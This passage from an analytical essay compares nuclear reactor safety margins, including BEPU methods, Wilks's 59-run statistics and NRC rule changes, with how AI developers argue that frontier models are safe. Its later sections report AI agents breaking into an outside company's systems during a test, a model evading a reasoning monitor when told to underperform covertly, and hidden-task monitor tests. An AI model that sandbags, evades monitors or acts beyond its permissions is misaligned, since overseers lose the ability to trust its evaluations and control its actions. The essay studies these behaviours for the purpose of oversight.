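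- Step 11: estimate how much the plant's condition at the start of the accident could vary.
- Steps 12 to 14: vary the inputs in the plant model, combine the uncertainties and state the total.

The team tried this on a large break in a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops. They varied seven inputs, including how well the fuel conducts heat and how fast water leaves through the break. Running the full code thousands of times was impractical, so they fitted a simpler formula to 184 calculated temperatures and sampled that formula 50,000 times. The 95th percentile of the peak temperature was 1447°F.

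They then added corrections for five effects that the formula did not cover. One was a programming error that exaggerated heat transfer. Another was nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water, which the code could not model. The team estimated these effects with bounding calculations and added them to the result:

| Cladding temperature (°F) | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
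| Mean, before corrections | 1162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile, before corrections | 1447 | 1399 | 1336 |
| Sum of corrections | 110 | 84 | 236 |
| 95th percentile, with corrections | 1557 | 1483 | 1572 |

The final figure of 1572°F is 628°F below the limit. The corrections raised the overall maximum by only 125°F, but they moved it from blowdown to late in reflood. Boyack and colleagues attribute the two largest corrections to defects in the code that better models could remove. Even in this realistic calculation, the analysts used pessimistic bounds where they could not quantify an effect.

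### Why 59 runs are enough

Fitting a formula takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, so the NRC's team used only seven. GRS, a German nuclear safety organization, proposed a method that avoids this problem, based on a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

For each run of the code, the analyst draws a random value for every uncertain input from its assumed distribution. Let T be the true 95th percentile of the peak temperature that these distributions produce. A single run has a 95 percent chance of falling below T. The runs are independent, so the chance that all N of them fall below T is 0.95^N. This first drops under 5 percent at 59 runs:

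0.95^58 ≈ 0.051

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

After 59 runs there is therefore a better than 95 percent chance that at least one has reached T. If any run has, the highest one has, so the highest of the 59 temperatures is an upper bound on the 95th percentile, with 95 percent confidence. Engineers call this a 95/95 result. The first 95 means that at most 5 percent of the possible outcomes are hotter than T. The second means that about one batch of 59 runs in 20 will contain no run as high as T.

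The number of runs required doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the shape of the output's distribution. In one analysis, GRS varied 50 inputs with 100 runs. A stricter standard requires more runs. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence takes 299, according to a summary by Horst Glaeser of GRS in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *OECD/CSNI Workshop on Best Estimate Methods and Uncertainty Evaluations* (2013).

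Random sampling avoids the compounding caused by setting every input high at once. For the product of five uncertain factors discussed earlier, the true 95th percentile was about 40 and the stacked figure about 3,700. The highest of 59 random products would typically be about 160, still four times the true value, because the maximum of a small sample usually lies well above the 95th percentile. With 93 runs, an analyst can instead use the second highest, which would typically be about 110.

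The guarantee applies to one batch, chosen in advance. Suppose a plant has exactly a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit. A batch of 59 runs will wrongly clear it a little under 5 percent of the time. If the analyst runs a second batch after a failure and reports only that one, the chance of wrongly clearing the plant rises to over 9 percent.

Specialists have also argued about how many runs are needed when there are several limits, as there are here for temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. Some extended Wilks's method to bound all the quantities together, which takes many more runs. GRS proposed counting a run as a success only if it meets every limit. Each run then either passes or fails, so 59 successes out of 59 again show, with 95 percent confidence, that the plant meets every limit at least 95 percent of the time. A regulator who only wants to know whether the plant passes needs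 nothing more, but this method does not give a separate bound for each quantity.

### What sampling cannot cover

The 95 percent applies only to the distributions the analyst supplied. If the range for some input is too narrow, extra runs will reproduce the mistake more precisely. Glaeser's summary emphasizes justifying these ranges much more than the dispute over the number of runs. The exact shape of each distribution matters less.

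Sampling also cannot reveal physics missing from the model or the limit. In its proposed rule *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC reported that researchers had found new ways cladding becomes brittle during this accident. An analyst could have calculated the temperature perfectly and still compared it with a limit that did not account for these effects. The NRC proposed new criteria, but in July 2026 the federal code still contained the old ones.

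The analyst also affects the answer. Teams using the same code get different results because they divide the plant into cells differently and choose different options. In BEMUSE, an international comparison, participants disagreed on the reference calculation even before they added any uncertainty. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency nevertheless judged the methods mature enough for licensing, but stressed that the quality of the results depends on the users' skill and experience.

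Pessimistic calculations can share these weaknesses, so they are not safer by default. Many countries accept a realistic code with pessimistic starting conditions and no uncertainty analysis. Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, tested this approach for a large German reactor. The "conservative" run used pessimistic values for reactor power, decay heat and three other inputs. Its peak temperature was above the 95/95 bound, but its temperature fell below that bound at other times during the accident, when the pessimistic starting conditions did not cover the errors in the code's models.

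Analysts can also choose pessimistic assumptions to get the answer they want. *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Approach in Nuclear Reactor Safety and Licensing* (D'Auria and Galassi, 2019) describes a challenge to a supposedly conservative calculation for the Kozloduy-3 reactor in Bulgaria. It distinguishes "driven" conservatism, in which analysts choose inputs that keep the result under the limit, from "rigorous" conservatism, in which they base the inputs on the available evidence. With rigorous inputs, the result exceeded the limit, and the reactor could not have operated at the power in question. A BEPU analysis supported its operation for a few more years.

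That case can be read as a warning about BEPU too. The operator of Angra-2 in Brazil also proposed a BEPU analysis after realizing that a conservative one would not meet requirements at high fuel power. Companies have a reason to try the realistic method when the pessimistic one fails, so independent checking matters. At Angra-2, the regulator brought in international institutions to make its own assessment.

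### The pessimism that remains

BEPU relaxes the pessimistic assumptions about the physics of an accident much more than those about which accident to analyze. American analysts must still consider breaks up to the complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system, and find the most severe. The NRC's general design criteria also require the emergency cooling to work after a single failure and without outside power. The 95th percentile temperature is therefore for a very unlikely accident with some of the safety equipment out of action.

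The amount of work required has slowed the change. In 2000, when the NRC relaxed the 102 percent power assumption for plants with more accurate instruments, it noted that most evaluations still used Appendix K. D'Auria and Galassi estimate that applying BEPU to every accident in a plant's safety report takes about 200 person-years, and they say it never became a widespread technology. Glaeser is more optimistic and lists ten countries and territories, including the United States, China and South Korea, that had used it in licensing by about 2011. But most of the applications concern large breaks.

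Companies that adopted realistic calculations often used up the margin they found. Glaeser reports that many American utilities applied to raise their reactors' power. The NRC had anticipated this in 1988 and argued that 5 percent more power would add less than 5 percent to the radioactive material available for release, which it considered negligible compared with the other uncertainties in a severe accident. But raising the power narrows the gap between the calculated temperature and the limit, and that gap had also protected against anything the analysts left out.

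### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to go much further, in response to Executive Order 14300. Its chairman, Nieh, said in the NRC (2026) announcement that the proposed rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The NRC expects the rule to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, covers almost every stage of a plant's life, and three parts directly concern accident calculations.

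One part of the proposal would let companies make changes to their calculation methods that now need NRC review without that review, provided they adopt an acceptable program for verifying and validating their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The argument for this is that a sound process can catch errors without a regulator examining each change, and that slow reviews discourage companies from adopting better models. The main objection comes from the NRC's own experience. In 1988 it said twenty years had shown that the most effective way to review a company's new methods was independent analysis with independent methods. The differences between analysts in BEMUSE also support independent analysis, because a company's program may well find programming errors but is less likely to reveal that another competent team would have modeled the plant differently.

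The NRC would also define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event", use "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to sort accidents between them, and take a graded approach to assessing each group. This sorting could matter more than any improvement in the temperature calculation, because moving an accident out of the design basis can remove a whole set of pessimistic assumptions. Fixed thresholds would make these decisions more predictable and harder to adjust case by case, but they would depend on estimates of how often rare accidents happen, and there are few data to support those estimates.

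The last part would make it easier to license fuel enriched above 5 percent uranium-235. The industry wants to enrich fuel to about 10 percent and keep it in the reactor longer. The Idaho review identifies the behavior of this heavily used fuel in a loss-of-coolant accident as a central safety question, because the pellets can break into fragments, shift inside the cladding and escape if the cladding bursts. The NRC says its new requirements would address this. The requirements need to do so because a calculation could show with 95/95 confidence that the cladding stays below 2200°F without showing that the core keeps a shape that water can cool.

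The NRC allowed 45 days for comments after publication. In mid-August, Appendix K still required analysts to add 20 percent to the 1971 decay heat figures.

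## Does this reasoning carry over to arguments that an AI system is safe?

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned research on what safety cases might look like for models more advanced than any that then existed. It thought a simple argument was enough for the models of the time, because tests could show that they lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control.

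An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question, whatever anyone wants it to do. The developer tests the model under strong elicitation, which is a serious effort to draw out the most it can do, for example with better prompts, extra tools or a version trained not to refuse. The developer then adds a margin for later improvement and treats the total as an upper limit on what the model can do. If that limit is below the level at which the model would be dangerous, the developer needs no special safeguards against that harm.

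When this argument fails, a developer can still be pessimistic in other ways. It can apply stricter safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, or assume the model may have bad aims and ask whether the safeguards would still work.

The companies justify these choices by their own frameworks, so the comparison with nuclear bounding cases is an inference from how the arguments work. It depends on whether the companies' arguments meet the three conditions of a bounding argument: no inputs are missing, every input is shifted in the harmful direction, and the true values stay within the bounds.

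### Stricter safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, without establishing that the model needed them. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3, are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved, but did not approach the threshold for these protections.

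Anthropic's rules at the time put the burden of proof on showing that a model did not need the stricter protections. In announcing the decision, Anthropic explained that a model needed them if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends this kind of precaution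 to other developers.

Anthropic was conservative for both of the usual reasons, uncertainty and convenience. It did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and finding out takes longer the closer a model is to the threshold. It had also decided in advance to use the stricter protections on its next most advanced model, partly to start improving them early. It recorded both reasons and said it might drop the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

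A "cannot rule it out" verdict is most useful when it prompts further investigation. The team with the store of self-heating packages went back to its specialists only after weeks of work. OpenAI followed up faster in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the level above High. It kept testing Astra and paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, so the pessimistic assumption had been correct.

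### Pathways nobody listed

Nuclear analysts start from a plant that engineers built to a specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that AI systems lack the clear boundaries, stable design and known ways of failing that traditional safety cases rely on. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterward what it can do. Its behavior can change with different prompts or further training. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not control when the model changes.

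For biological misuse at the High level, OpenAI analyzes in depth three scenarios that its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "representative", each with a different pathogen and attacker. Representative scenarios are not bounding cases, and when attackers' plans are unknown, it is difficult to see how anyone could show that no other attack would be worse.

OpenAI has also had an incident that did not depend on an attacker, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI says the incident exposed vulnerabilities in how it ran training and tests, and it paused some training for two weeks to fix them. Its analysis of Astra covers unauthorized actions by the model as well as misuse by people, and applies to both development and release.

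The incident supports one of Feakins and colleagues' main criticisms of AI safety cases, which is that the cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it did not crash during a test.

### Which direction is worse?

Some hazards are greater when a model runs below full strength, so testing it at its strongest is not always pessimistic, even though more capable models are usually more dangerous. OpenAI gave Astra hidden tasks and had a monitor look for signs of them in the model's written reasoning. The monitor missed more attempts when Astra reasoned less, apparently because longer reasoning gave Astra more chances to mention the task. Testing only at the highest reasoning effort would therefore have understated the problem, much as sizing a tank's cooling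 for the hottest liquor hid the danger of overcooling. A second monitor, which also saw the model's actions, caught every attempt.

The effect of refusals also depends on what is being assessed. A model that refuses dangerous requests is safer to release but harder to test, because the refusals hide what it can do. Developers therefore need to test at least two cases, measuring capability on a version without refusals and protection on the version customers will get.

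Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested variants with full protections and variants with the separate filters around the model switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests on one hazardous task when the filters were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full protections had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the weakness.

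### Is a test score a ceiling?

Where refusals remain, OpenAI sets a bound on their effect by counting each one as a correct answer. It did this for GPT-6 Astra on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with thresholds based on how well experts perform:

| Test | Threshold (%) | Actual score (%) | Score with refusals counted as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 56 | 63 |
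| Published lab protocols | 54 | 41 | 45 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63 | 90 |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36 | 48 | 63 |

The assumption changes the result of only one test, on tacit knowledge. SecureBio instead leaves refusals out of its scores, which in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. This method would give Astra about 86 percent on the tacit knowledge test, so the more realistic treatment also puts it above the threshold.

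This bound covers only refusals. OpenAI describes its tests as a "lower bound" on capability, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. A bounding argument needs an upper bound, so the developer has to add a margin to the test score, and the test does not show how large that margin must be.

Tests are therefore much better at establishing danger than at ruling it out. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used web browser, gave it no hints and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. This result and a successful attack on an operating system are strong evidence that Astra belonged at Critical. But a browser test that stopped after a day would have produced no working attack. Irregular, an outside security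 company, also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets and conditions may have differed, but anyone who had only Irregular's results could have made a reasonable inability argument for a model that had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made an inability argument about Astra in biology, claiming that the model is not capable enough to reach the Critical level. Astra scored below the threshold on all four of the biological prediction tests OpenAI used. The closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set three of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and concedes that setting them is difficult. The conclusion is plausible, because Astra hardly improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two of the tests and was well below the threshold in three. But nobody has shown that the margin on the closest test is big enough to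 allow for the possibility that testing failed to bring out Astra's full ability.

The design of a test can also cause low scores. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. It scored zero. Picking one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time, so the zero is doubtful evidence of an upper limit on Astra's ability.

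The margin is hardest to set if a model might underperform on purpose. Developers can test whether they would notice by assuming the worst about the model's aims and instructing it to underperform. When OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, whereas it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A hidden drop of 16 points would be larger than the 9 points by which Astra fell short of the threshold on published lab protocols. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

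AISI's tests of Astra suggest the same thing. Astra followed a constraint on its written reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors. The nuclear analogy is weakest here, because a reactor may behave unexpectedly but cannot recognize an inspection and change its behavior in response.

### Could developers calculate the risk realistically?

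A best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis needs a model checked against experiments, a justified range for each input, and a limit to compare with the result. AI developers have only some of these. OpenAI gave 95 percent confidence intervals for ChatGPT agent's test scores, but cautioned that they reflect only how much its answers vary across repeated attempts at the same problems. The intervals can be too narrow for small tests, and they do not cover the difference between answering questions and carrying out an attack.

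The statistics behind the 59 reactor runs apply to AI in principle. If a model behaves well in N independent trials that are typical of its real use, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in N cases. OpenAI ran Astra through more than 54,000 tasks based on its staff's coding work. A perfect record would have put the rate below about 1 in 18,000. Astra's record was not perfect, though monitors raised about half as many serious flags as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing that a behavior occurs less than once in a million uses would take about 3 million trials in which it never occurred, and even those would prove little if the model could distinguish them from real use.

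Estimating the harm from misuse requires more inputs. Anthropic says it is unsure of some, including the number of potential attackers, how long they would need access to the model and how complex their task would be. Suppose an analyst simplifies the estimate to the product of three independent log-normal factors, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median and a 5th percentile a tenth of its median. Random sampling would avoid the overestimate that comes from multiplying three high values together. But the harm at the 95th percentile would still be nearly 3,000 times the harm at the 5th, so the calculation would settle whether the harm is below the limit only if the limit lay outside that range.

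The factor of ten in this example is invented, and a real analyst would have little to replace it with. The nearest equivalent to a reactor test rig is an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do real laboratory work. OpenAI says further studies of this kind might change its High rating for Astra. The analyst would also have no numerical limit to compare a calculated result with, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

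### The dispute over AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice behind it. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. They want developers to identify hazards first and to maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

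The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe when they should be collecting evidence both for and against its safety. Feakins and colleagues reply that writing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that engineers have long made the same complaint about bad safety cases.

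Nuclear experience supports part of each view. The safety case writer who argued away two fires did what Greenblatt fears. But the safety case stated the assumed rate, so anyone could compare it with the record. AISI similarly favors detailed cases because it thinks they are easier to check for flaws than high-level arguments, even when some details are guesses. When a search for problems finds none, AISI also wants reasons to trust the result, such as evidence that the people trying to break the safeguards were capable and had an incentive to succeed.

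Greenblatt also doubts that companies could make a high-assurance case for far more capable systems if those arrive soon, or that companies would stop if they could not make one. OpenAI's delays to Astra show that an unwelcome finding can change a company's plans, at least for several weeks. The delays are weak evidence about what a company would do if a delay might last for years.

A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator, whereas OpenAI's own leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group. The company published only a summary of the report behind the decision. Outside testers contributed under time pressure. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, and SecureBio had 18 days from first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra to deliver its final report. SecureBio still found a weakness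 that OpenAI then fixed, which is a good reason to give such testers more time.

### When every model gets the same verdict

Precautionary ratings help people choose between models only if some models don't receive them. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, but OpenAI's High rating in biology no longer separates its main models. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in that family, from the flagship to the fastest and cheapest. GPT-6 Astra received it in September, still as a precaution, 14 months after ChatGPT agent did. Both GPT-6.2 models have it too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

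Upper bounds in nuclear safety have the same weakness, since they do not rank hazards. This weakness matters less if the models' ratings still differ in another category. For instance, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, but not GPT-6.2 Sol. In biology, the tests for the Critical level now have to distinguish the models.

The underlying scores can show differences between models with the same rating, but only while the tests remain hard enough. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests because models may be scoring too close to the maximum. If it does not replace them, it will have less evidence for confirming or lifting the High rating.
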